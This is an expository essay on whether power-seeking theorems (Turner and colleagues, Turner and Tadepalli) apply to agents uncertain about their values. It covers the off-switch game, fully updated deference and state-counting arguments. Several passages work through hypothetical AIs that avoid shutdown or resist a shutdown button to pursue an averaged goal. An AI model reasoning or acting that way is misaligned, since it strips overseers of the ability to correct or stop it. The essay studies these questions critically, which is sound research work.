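# Do power-seeking theorems apply to an agent that is uncertain about its values?

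## Two kinds of uncertainty about goals

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about artificial agents. They show that, for most of a wide range of goals an agent might have in a given environment, the best course of action keeps options open, avoids shutdown or acquires resources. Most of the later theorems build on one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The theorems matter because a leading argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic rests on the claim that such systems will seek power.

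A different group of researchers wants to build machines that are unsure what their goal should be and learn about it from people. Both literatures use a probability distribution over goals, but whether a theorem from one applies directly in the other depends partly on whose uncertainty the distribution represents.

### A machine at a fork

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states (the situations an agent can be in), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For example, a machine in a corridor can either shut down or go through a door into a workshop, where it can take up one of three jobs, A, B or C. It then does that job for ever. Shutdown is also permanent; Turner and colleagues call a state that leads only to itself a terminal state. A policy is a rule that picks an action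 in every state, and this machine has four policies worth distinguishing: shut down, or enter the workshop and do A, B or C.

The machine's goal comes in through a reward function $R$, a rule that gives each state a number. At each time step the machine collects the number of the state it is in, and it multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting makes early rewards count for more and keeps the sum of an endless stream finite. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the totals are

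$$\text{shut down:}\quad R(\text{corridor}) + 9\,R(\text{shutdown})$$

$$\text{enter, then do A:}\quad R(\text{corridor}) + 0.9\,R(\text{workshop}) + 8.1\,R(\text{A})$$

The 9 is the sum 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on. Job A starts one step later, so its sum lacks the first term and comes to 8.1.

An optimal policy is one with the highest total. If $R$ gives 1 to job A and 0 to every other state, entering has a total of 8.1 and shutting down has a total of 0, so the optimal policy is to enter. If $R$ gives the 1 to shutdown instead, the totals are 9 for shutting down and 0 for entering, and the machine shuts down because the model includes no built-in preference for staying on.

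Still, three of its four possible end points are behind the door, and it has to stay on to reach any of them. The instrumental convergence thesis is a much more general version of this observation. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual form, which is that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The stock illustration, from Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that only wants to play chess and resists being switched off because it could then no longer play.

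In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence, that something is useful for most goals and that most agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of his goals, he says, but he would still not rob a bank, so the second claim needs its own argument. No one claims convergence for every goal, either. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a woman who cares enormously about her oak tree. She will not cut it down for timber, and it doesn't matter that most other goals she could have had would recommend it.

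### A machine that learns what to value

So far the machine has had one reward function and no doubts about it. An uncertain machine has several candidates, its value hypotheses, and a probability for each. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, models an agent of this type, which holds a probability distribution over different values and updates it when new information comes in. The machine's probabilities after it has seen some evidence $e$ make up its value posterior, and Bayes' rule gives them:

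$$P(R \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(e \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

Here $P(R)$ is the machine's prior, the probability it gave to hypothesis $R$ before seeing the evidence $e$, and $P(e \mid R)$ is how probable that evidence would be if $R$ were right. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. To calculate $P(e \mid R)$, the machine needs a model of how people would behave if $R$ were what they valued. If that model predicts the same behaviour under every hypothesis, watching people will never change the machine's beliefs.

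The machine in the corridor now has two hypotheses about its goal. Under *work*, job A earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Under *rest*, shutdown earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The machine starts with 80% on *work* and 20% on *rest*, and it ranks policies by their expected total, which is the average of the totals under the two hypotheses, weighted by probability. Entering and doing A is worth 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48, while shutting down is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so the machine goes through the door.

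Then a person reaches for the off switch. Suppose the machine assigns this a probability of 10% if *work* is right and 90% if *rest* is right. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.08 for *work* and 0.18 for *rest*, and dividing by their sum, 0.26, gives a posterior of about 31% for *work* and 69% for *rest*. Entering is now worth about 2.5 and shutting down about 6.2, so the machine shuts itself down.

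In one sense the agent's goal never changed. It was always trying to maximise whichever reward function is the right one, and the evidence changed its estimate of which one that is. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* calls such a standing aim a meta-utility function. Bostrom counts protecting one's own final goals among the convergent aims. An agent certain of its goal has a reason to stop people from changing it, but an uncertain agent can welcome what people tell it about *work* and *rest* because its final aim stays intact.

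### Whose probabilities

The same 80% and 20% can instead describe an observer's uncertainty about the machine. Suppose an engineer finds the machine in a warehouse with its documentation missing. She knows that the manufacturer installed the *work* reward function in 80% of its units and the *rest* reward function in the others, and that each unit is certain of the one it has. She therefore gives an 80% probability that this unit will go through the door. Seeing someone reach for the off switch does not change her forecast, provided the machine can still get to the door first. For a *work* unit, entering is worth 8.1 and shutdown is worth 0 whatever people want, and a *rest* unit was going to shut down anyway. Evidence about the machine itself would change her forecast. For example, if she sees it enter the workshop, she can be sure that it is a *work* unit.

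Unlike the engineer's 80%, the uncertain machine's 80% is an input to the machine's choice. The engineer's figure gives the odds between two machines that behave differently. The uncertain machine makes a single choice using a weighted sum, so the size of the rewards under each hypothesis matters as well as the hypothesis's probability. Both kinds of uncertainty can occur together, since the engineer might not know which prior the designers gave to an uncertain machine.

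If the oak tree's owner knows what she values, the other goals she might have had are irrelevant. An agent that is uncertain about its values can't dismiss such goals as easily, because for all it knows, it ought to have some of them.

Most writing on instrumental convergence addresses the engineer's problem of predicting an agent whose goals are unknown. Bostrom asked how much one can infer about a superintelligence while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow likewise begins with a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assumes we know nothing about its intrinsic desires. Turner and colleagues introduce their distribution as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". They have in mind cases where one knows the environment in which a system will run but not the exact form of its reward, or where one wants to reason about future agents whose details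 nobody knows yet.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, most explicitly represents ignorance of an agent's final goals with a randomly generated utility function, which scores final outcomes much as a reward function scores states. He infers from this ignorance that the distribution over utility functions should be symmetric, meaning that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities in a different order. He also infers that the distribution should rule out no utility function in advance. These assumptions are sensible for someone who knows nothing about the agent, but an agent that has spent time watching people would need some other reason to hold symmetric beliefs about what they value.

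Thorstad presents the same mathematics in terms of the agent's own uncertainty. Where Turner and colleagues refer to "our prior beliefs", he writes that "agents have some credences c over possible reward functions" (credences are degrees of belief), and he defines the power of a state relative to them. He is not consistent about this, since in the theorem itself $c$ stands for "any credences we might have about reward". The proofs are unaffected because the theorem is about distributions, regardless of who holds them. Turner and colleagues note that their results don't depend on anyone being uncertain, since they also hold for a distribution that puts all its weight on one reward function.

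In Turner and colleagues' model, the probability that an action is optimal is the chance of drawing a reward function for which some optimal policy takes that action. Each reward function gets its own optimal policy, as if the agent knew that function for certain. For the engineer, the resulting 80% is a forecast of the machine's behaviour. On Thorstad's wording, it is the machine's own confidence that entering is optimal, and the machine still has to decide how to act on it.

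### The hope that an uncertain machine will ask

An agent's uncertainty about its own goals matters in practice because Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes building agents that have it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he argues that AI research was wrong to settle on machines that pursue fixed objectives. People can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a fixed objective will try to secure it, including by acquiring resources and defending itself against interference. Russell would instead give the machine the sole objective of realising human preferences, leave it uncertain at the start about what those preferences are, and make human behaviour its ultimate source of information about them.

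The formal version is the assistance game, in which a machine's job is to maximise a reward function that only a person knows. The machine starts with a prior over that function and updates it as the two interact. Russell lists several results. A machine that is uncertain about the person's preferences has a non-negative incentive to let itself be switched off, a result from a small model called the off-switch game. It tends to leave alone features of the world whose value it does not know. Even when it knows nothing about human preferences, it will take actions that expand what the person can do, so the power it creates goes first to the person.

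Russell attributes these benefits to the possibility of learning more from people about their preferences. If no further evidence about preferences could ever arrive, the machine could replace its hypotheses with their average and would then face the same decision problem as a machine with one definite objective.

Arbital gives a worked example of how deference might arise. An AI starts with three candidate utility functions, each with a probability of one third. It comes to favour the first and begins to act on it, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that the first candidate is wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each. If no available action serves both well, and if the AI expects people to pursue the right one competently after it is shut down, its best option is to let the programmers press the button.

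Both conditions can fail. Suppose the two remaining candidate goals are making paperclips and making staples. A universe filled half with paperclips and half with staples probably scores better on average than anything people would do, so the AI carries on. It may also be able to avoid shutdown, learn all it can from people, and only then act on what it has learned. If it expects this to go well, it has a reason to resist the shutdown button now, partly because it is uncertain about its goal.

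The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), on Astral Codex Ten, gives a comic version of the problem. People celebrate having built an AI that tries to optimise their preferences instead of its own. The AI then announces that it will tile the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour. It can learn from people which colour they prefer, but no answer would stop it from making paperclips.

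The machine in the corridor can get into the same position if it has three hypotheses about its goal, one for each job, and assigns zero probability to shutdown. It then has reason to ask people which job they want done, but not before it goes through the door, because it will go through it whatever they answer.

Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, where "most" is defined by counting reward functions across relabelled versions of the world's states. An uncertain machine has one posterior over reward functions, which depends on the prior its designers chose and on what it has seen people do. The theorem therefore doesn't directly show that most of the machine's hypotheses favour keeping options open. If they did, the machine might keep its options open while it asked people all its questions. What, if anything, does the count imply about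 the machine's posterior, and about how a machine with that posterior would act?

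## The theorem on optimal policies

The machine in the corridor has three end points behind the door and one in front of it. Turner and colleagues turn that imbalance into a theorem by swapping rewards between end points. Swapping the rewards for shutting down and job A turns any reward function that makes the machine shut down into one that makes it go through the door. The same swap doesn't always do the reverse, because the machine may still go through the door for job B.

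### What a policy visits

A policy's total depends on the rewards and on how much time the machine spends in each state. The policy's visit distribution is a list of those times, with one entry per state:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ is the starting state, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the machine occupies at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in where the machine goes. The entries of the visit distribution are the numbers that multiplied each reward in the machine's totals. At $\gamma = 0.9$, they are 1 and 9 for shutting down, and 1, 0.9 and 8.1 for entering and doing job A. Every visit distribution adds up to 10 at this discount rate, so changing the policy can only move visits from one state to another.

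Turner and colleagues formalize an agent's options in a state as the set of all visit distributions it can produce from there. The machine has one option once it has shut down and three in the workshop. If it could move freely between jobs A and B, it could also alternate between them, but alternating would never be strictly better than sticking with whichever job gave more reward. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated, and they can ignore it in their results.

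### Swapping the rewards

The options on the two sides of the door involve different states, so comparing them requires relabelling the states. An involution is a relabelling that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone, so applying it twice restores the original labels. A set A of visit distributions contains a copy of a set B if some involution turns every member of B into a member of A.

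The corridor as it stands fails this test, because no relabelling can turn a list with entries of 1 and 9 into a list with entries of 1, 0.9 and 8.1. If the machine instead had to spend one step powering down before it was off, shutting down would give 1 visit to the corridor, 0.9 to powering down and 8.1 to shutdown. Swapping powering down with the workshop, and shutdown with job A, would turn this into the visit distribution for entering the workshop and doing A. The options behind the door would then contain a copy of the shutdown option, with jobs B and C left over.

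Suppose a reward function makes shutting down strictly better than entering, and let $v$ be the total for shutting down. Every option behind the door then has a total below $v$. Apply the same swap to the rewards, exchanging the workshop's reward with that of powering down, and job A's with that of shutdown. Entering and doing A now has a total of $v$, because each state on that path has the reward that the matching state on the shutdown path had before. Shutting down now has the previous total for entering and doing A, which was below $v$. The swapped reward function therefore strictly favours entering.

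Two different reward functions can't become the same one after the swap, since swapping again would recover both. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours entering, so at least as many favour entering as favour shutdown. Some reward functions that favour entering are not the partner of any that favours shutdown. For example, if job B gives far more reward than anything else, it still does after the swap, so the machine enters either way.

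### What "most" counts

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "at least as many" has to be counted within a finite set. Turner and colleagues use the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all its relabelled versions. With the powering-down step included, the corridor has seven states, so the orbit of the *work* reward function has seven members, each of which gives the reward of 1 to a different state. At $\gamma = 0.9$, four of them favour entering (those that reward the workshop or a job) and two, including the *rest* reward function, favour shutting down. The seventh rewards the corridor, where the machine already is, and favours neither.

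A probability distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, since a relabelling can be applied to every reward function in it at once. Let $f_1(\mathcal{D})$ be the probability that entering is optimal when the reward function comes from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and let $f_2(\mathcal{D})$ be the same probability for shutting down. The "most" inequality between them holds when, for every $\mathcal{D}$,

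$$\left|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit of } \mathcal{D} : f_1(\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right| \;\geq\; \left|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit of } \mathcal{D} : f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right|$$

The vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. Turner and colleagues picture the members of each orbit voting, and entering wins or ties in every orbit.

The words "for every $\mathcal{D}$" mean that the count comes out this way in every orbit, not that every distribution favours the option with more power. Many members of an orbit can favour the option with less. For example, the distribution that puts 80% on *work* and 20% on *rest* has an orbit of 42 members, one for each way of choosing a state to reward with probability 80% and another to reward with probability 20%. At $\gamma = 0.9$, entering is more likely to be optimal under 28 of them and shutting down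 under 14. The distribution with 80% on *rest* and 20% on *work* is one of the 14. A machine with those beliefs is not a counterexample to the theorem, and the theorem does not make it likely that entering is right for that machine.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about single reward functions. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, and points out that swapping the values would make it prefer another option. The agent will still shut down, since "this agent maximizes her values and not involutions thereof". He is right about this agent, and Turner and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They note that a distribution concentrated on a single state can make an action certain to be optimal even if it would otherwise be unlikely to be optimal.

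The inequality is also weaker than "most" implies, because an even split satisfies it. Turner and colleagues write "at least as many", and Thorstad keeps that wording in his prose, but his formula uses "more than". That strict version would be false for a reward function that gives every state the same number. Its orbit has only one member, which favours neither side, so both counts are zero. One-member orbits can also make the result stronger. If a distribution draws each state's reward independently from the same source, relabelling the states never changes it, so the inequality has to hold for that distribution itself.

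### The result for every discount rate

Turner and colleagues' proposition 6.9 applies the swap argument to two actions, $a$ and $a'$, that an agent can take in some state. It has two conditions:

- The visit distributions available after $a$ contain a copy of those available after $a'$.
- The agent can only reach the states that follow $a$ or $a'$ by taking one of those two actions, or an action with identical effects.

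If both hold, then at every discount rate from 0 to 1, $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$ for most distributions, in the orbit sense. If $a$ also offers an undominated option outside the copy, the reverse claim is false at every rate strictly between 0 and 1. This extra condition rules out the case where every orbit splits evenly.

The second condition keeps the swap from changing the value of any other option. If the corridor also had a back door, from which the machine could reach job A but no other job, swapping the rewards for shutdown and job A would change the back door's value too. The back door might then become the best choice. In that case, the swap would turn rewards that favor shutting down into rewards that favor the back door instead of the front door.

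In the paper's running example, an agent stands between two rooms and can also shut down. Each room has an entry state, which leads to an upper and a lower state. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of these for as long as it likes. In the left-hand room, it can stay only in the lower state, because the upper one leads straight to it. Swapping the two rooms state for state shows that the right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one, plus the option of staying in the upper state. Going right is therefore optimal for most reward functions compared with going left, however patient the agent is.

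Turner and colleagues acknowledge that exact copies are hard to find, and the original corridor shows that a small departure from an exact copy can reverse the count. Suppose we remove the powering-down step, so that there are six states again, and give them rewards of −1, −1,000, −1,000,000 and so on, each a thousand times worse than the last. Entering now puts the machine in the workshop for one step, and the gaps are so wide that the worst state on a route determines its total. Entering beats shutting down only if shutdown has a worse reward than both the workshop and the best job. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this holds for 324 of the 720 ways to assign the six rewards, and the other 396 favour shutting down. Wide enough gaps produce the same count at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

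Thorstad applies the every-discount-rate result to the two-room example and concludes that most reward functions favour either room over shutting down. But the result requires each room to contain a copy of the shutdown option, and neither does, because each room has an entry state that the agent passes through once and shutdown has no such state. Turner and colleagues argue for shutdown avoidance only in agents that maximise average reward, and Thorstad leaves out the average-reward results to keep the mathematics manageable.

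### Average reward and shutdown

For an agent that maximises average reward, only the long run matters, not the states it passes through on the way. Its options are the recurrent state distributions, which give the long-run share of time it spends in each state. The machine in the original corridor has four of these: all of its time in shutdown, in job A, in job B or in job C. The workshop is no longer included, because the machine only passes through it, so the mismatch it caused disappears.

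Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, $D$ and $D'$, that are reachable from the same state. It requires $D$ to contain a copy of $D'$. It also requires the agent's other undominated long-run options to share no states with either set, so that the swap again leaves those options unchanged. Then, for most distributions in the orbit sense, ending up in $D$ is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in $D'$. If $D$ has an undominated member outside the copy, the reverse claim fails.

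Corollary 6.14 applies this to states where an agent can stay put. If the agent can reach at least two such states with certainty, then for any one of them, most distributions make the best long-run outcome at least as likely to be something else as to be that state. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim fails. In the corridor, shutdown is one of four places to stay. With the six rewards from −1 downwards, 540 of the 720 arrangements now favour entering, because shutdown gets the best of the four relevant rewards in a quarter of them. The corollary itself guarantees only that at least as many arrangements favour entering as favour shutdown.

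The corollary concerns where agents end up, and an agent can enter a state without staying in it. In an example from Turner and colleagues, average-optimal robots tend not to idle for ever in the exact centre of a room, but they may well cross it. No agent can pass through shutdown on the way to somewhere else, so an agent that tends to end up elsewhere must avoid entering it at all.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player around a maze. They keep the game's rules but discard its scoring, allowing any reward function over the game's states. Suppose a ghost is immediately to the player's left. Going left kills the player and leads to a "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the board and never changes. If the player goes another way, they can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes that are unavailable after going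 left. The corollary implies that most reward functions make it average-optimal not to go left, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual scoring.

The corollary gives the player a reason to avoid this particular death now, but it does not imply that most reward functions make the player survive indefinitely. A player who dies somewhere else leaves a different final board, so later deaths are among the outcomes that going left would rule out.

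The argument becomes most contentious when applied to real machines. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) wrote that his theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals an agent could have conflict with ours. A count over orbits doesn't justify "very probably" without a further claim about how likely each goal is.

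Thorstad shows that the count depends heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave, and where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. Suppose the corridor machine maximizes its average reward and can choose among a hundred ways to sleep and three jobs. Then 100 out of every 103 arrangements of distinct rewards would send it to sleep. Thorstad sees two possible responses. If we accept the result, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the hundred ways to sleep are much the same and value them similarly, then counting states was already a poor guide to shutdown.

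The second response is more plausible, and the theorem remains mathematically valid under it. If a reward function treats a hundred kinds of sleep alike, most members of its orbit redistribute its rewards across sleep and work so that the kinds of sleep are no longer all treated alike. Someone who expects an agent to see sleep as a single outcome therefore has information about its goals that counting members of the orbit leaves out.

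### Measuring power

So far "power" has meant having more options. Turner and colleagues also define a numerical measure, POWER, based on the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a given state, it is the reward per step that the agent could expect to earn from the next step onwards, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

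$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward available from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The fraction in front turns the sum over all future steps into an average, so the measure doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The measure uses a separate best policy for each reward function, as does the probability that an action is optimal.

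The paper calculates three values in the two-room example, with each state's reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent collects the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2 across draws, so the state's POWER is 1/2.

From the lower state of the right-hand room, the agent can stay put or move up and stay there. It picks the better of two independent rewards and collects it at every step from then on. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so this state has a POWER of 2/3.

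The lower state of the left-hand room is more awkward. The agent can stay, or it can alternate with the upper state, which always sends it back. If the lower state has the better reward, the agent stays. If the upper one does, the agent can only collect its reward on every other step. On the first, third and fifth steps from now it gets the better of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On the second, fourth and sixth it gets the lower state's reward, which averages 1/2. Each even step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the odd step before it, so the POWER is

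$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$ this is about 0.61. It falls from 2/3 towards about 0.58 as $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1, because a more patient agent gives more weight to the steps where it has no choice.

These figures are for one reward distribution. If the agent is certain that only shutdown is rewarded, shutdown has the highest POWER in the example. Turner and colleagues get a more general ranking by counting over orbits again. Their proposition 6.6 applies when the visit distributions available from one state contain a copy of the undominated ones available from another. The first state, which has more options, then has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward distributions with bounded rewards, at every discount rate. With average reward, the corresponding proposition 6.12 requires only a copy of the undominated long-run options.

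Such rankings hold for one pair of states at a time. Most distributions give shutdown no more POWER than the left-hand state, and most give the left-hand state no more than the right-hand one. But these may be different majorities, so most distributions don't necessarily rank all three states in that order. Tarsney reaches a related conclusion in his own framework: one can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. He thinks convergence on power is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

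POWER differs most where actions are hard to undo. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. For a patient agent with $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit is 0.01. Such an agent therefore gains or loses little POWER by moving around a building when it can always walk back, but could lose a great deal by going through a door that locks behind it.

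Optimal agents don't always seek POWER. An appendix to the paper describes an environment where an agent can go north or north-east. With independent uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1, north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and north-east to one with 2/3. Yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3. Every undominated long-run option after going north-east is also available after going north, so for most reward functions going north for the extra POWER is a detour. POWER is an average over reward functions, so a few large gains can raise it, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best.

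The two measures agree at a simple fork, where one action leads to a set of long-run outcomes, another leads to a separate set, and the first set contains a copy of the second. Most distributions make the first action at least as likely to be average-optimal, and most also give it at least as much POWER. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

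### What the proofs leave open

These results all assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. Most real tasks are only partly observable, and irregular randomness in how an environment responds can remove the similarity that theorem 6.13 needs. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold in more realistic settings, but they haven't proved it.

The theorems also don't cover resource accumulation. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" extrapolates from its results to conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But its model has only one agent, and the paper acknowledges that it has no formal account yet of when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else. An agent could keep its options open without making other people worse off.

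In a footnote to the definition of "most", Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting every member of an orbit equally is a choice, since designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion, they say that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power under their conditions. They add that there is prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The theorem doesn't settle this last claim, which is about how designers make mistakes. For a machine that is unsure of its values, the corresponding information is whatever it has learned from people, which may make some members of an orbit far more probable than others.

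Finally, the theorems describe agents that find the best policy for whatever reward function they have. A person buying a lottery ticket has an available policy that picks the winning number, but it would be odd to say that this person has the power to win. Turner and colleagues use this example to introduce a version of POWER for agents that know only some of their policies. Under this version, such an agent can gain power by taking the branch with fewer options, if those are the options it knows how to reach. Their proofs about which actions are optimal for most reward functions do not cover such an agent, though Turner's dissertation extends the swap argument to many other ways of making decisions.

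## Decision procedures that can be retargeted

The swap argument assumes only that if an agent chooses shutdown, swapping the rewards in the right way will make it choose something else. An agent that always picks the best option has this property, and so does an agent that always picks the worst one. If the latter shuts down because shutdown has the lowest reward, swapping that reward with job A's makes it choose job A. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use this property to prove a more general theorem, without assuming that the agent chooses optimally. They call a decision procedure retargetable if permuting its input can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

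### Three ways to finish a game

Turner and Tadepalli reduce Pac-Man to three outcomes. Either a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. The procedure's input is a utility function that gives 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order, so its orbit has six members. Four procedures respond to them as follows:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann chooser's chance of surviving | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
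|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | dies | survives | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | dies | survives | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survives | survives | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survives | survives | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survives | dies | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survives | dies | over 0.999 | 1 |

The maximiser and the minimiser each survive under four of the six inputs, though not the same four. The Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with a probability proportional to $e^u$, where $u$ is the outcome's utility, so here it nearly always does what the maximiser does. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3. According to the paper's caption, survival has a two-thirds majority for all four procedures, but this is wrong for the satisficer, which favours survival under two inputs and is indifferent under the other four. No input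 makes the satisficer favour death, so it still favours survival more often than death.

In general, a procedure takes an input $\theta$ from a set $\Theta$ of possible inputs, and $p(X \mid \theta)$ is the probability that it then picks an outcome in the set $X$. Definition 3.3 calls the procedure simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a single permutation $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$,

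$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; p(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < p(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta)$$

For the maximiser, if $A$ is death and $B$ is the two kinds of survival, $\phi$ can swap death and cherry. If death had the highest utility before the swap, cherry has it afterwards. Simple retargetability is enough for the "most" inequality in the theorem on optimal policies, where "most" means that at least as many members of each orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$.

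Definition 3.5 gives a stronger property, multiple retargetability. It requires $n$ permutations for each orbit, which must meet three conditions for every input in the orbit that favours $A$:

1. Each permutation turns the input into one that favours $B$.
2. Each permuted input is still in $\Theta$.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same input, even if they start from different ones.

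Theorem 3.6 then guarantees that in every orbit at least $n$ times as many inputs favour $B$ as favour $A$. The proof shows that each input that favours $A$ has $n$ partners that favour $B$, and that no two inputs share a partner. In the table, two inputs make the maximiser die. Swapping death with cherry gives each of them one partner, and swapping death with apple gives each another. These four partners are the four inputs that make the maximiser survive.

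The theorem also gives a stronger result for the corridor. With average reward, swapping shutdown with any of the three jobs retargets the machine, so the majority for entering is at least three to one. The earlier corollary did not rule out an even split. Turner and colleagues had only conjectured that a larger set of options would produce a proportionally larger majority.

### Random and stubborn choosers

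A procedure can be retargetable without having goals. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a number from 1 to 6 as its input and makes the player die only if the number is 1. Changing the input from 1 to any other number makes the player survive, so five of the six inputs lead to survival.

Their random chooser ignores its input and picks each of the three outcomes with probability 1/3, so it survives with probability 2/3. It meets the definition trivially because no input makes it favour death. Their stubborn chooser dies under every input, and no permutation changes that, so it is not retargetable from death to survival.

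By the same definition, a chooser that always chose survival would be retargetable from death to survival. The technical term therefore covers both procedures that respond to their input and procedures that favour $B$ whatever anyone wants, a difference that matters greatly to someone hoping to steer a machine.

### Training agents to leave a room

It is hard to check every possible input to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains an agent by rewarding some of its behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli try to predict whether such training would tend to produce an agent that leaves the first room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects items in a temple. They give an argument about training, with proofs for some of the simpler procedures, but they ran no experiment.

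The first example is a maximiser whose reward depends only on which screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are available outside the first room than inside it, because the player can have more combinations of points and items there. If $n$ is the ratio of screens outside to screens inside, rounded down, then at least $n$ times as many permuted reward functions make the maximiser leave as make it stay.

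"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" considers learning algorithms that play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The rewards depend only on the items the player holds at the end, with a separate weight for each kind of item. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. No choice of weights produces an agent that leaves, so DQN can't be retargeted toward leaving by changing them.

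Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key, while an agent that leaves can also get a sword. If every weight is positive and no two are equal, training produces an agent that stays only if the key is worth more than the sword. Swapping those two weights then produces an agent that goes for the sword. (If the agent could always finish with both items, it would leave for any positive weights, and the algorithm would be retargetable in the trivial sense.)

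In their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can point them at many different tasks, and that better ones will be more retargetable. Turner likewise wrote in his dissertation that useful training processes are often retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli conclude from this that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. Besides the theorem, that conclusion requires that different reward settings give an agent different internal goals, which they offer as speculation.

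The count also depends on what the rewards are attached to. Suppose four of the player's five opening moves lead to death and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If the procedure attaches rewards to moves, most permutations make it choose one of the four fatal moves. If it attaches them to final outcomes, most permutations make it climb down, because more outcomes can be reached that way. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

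### Choosing by expected utility

An appendix to the paper covers a broad class of procedures that includes Bayesian agents. It represents each option as a list $\mathbf{x}$ of outcome probabilities, and a utility function as a list $\mathbf{u}$ with one number per outcome. The option's expected utility is $\mathbf{x}^\top\mathbf{u}$, the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. A procedure is EU-determined if its chance of picking an option from a set depends only on the expected utilities of the options in that set and of all available options.

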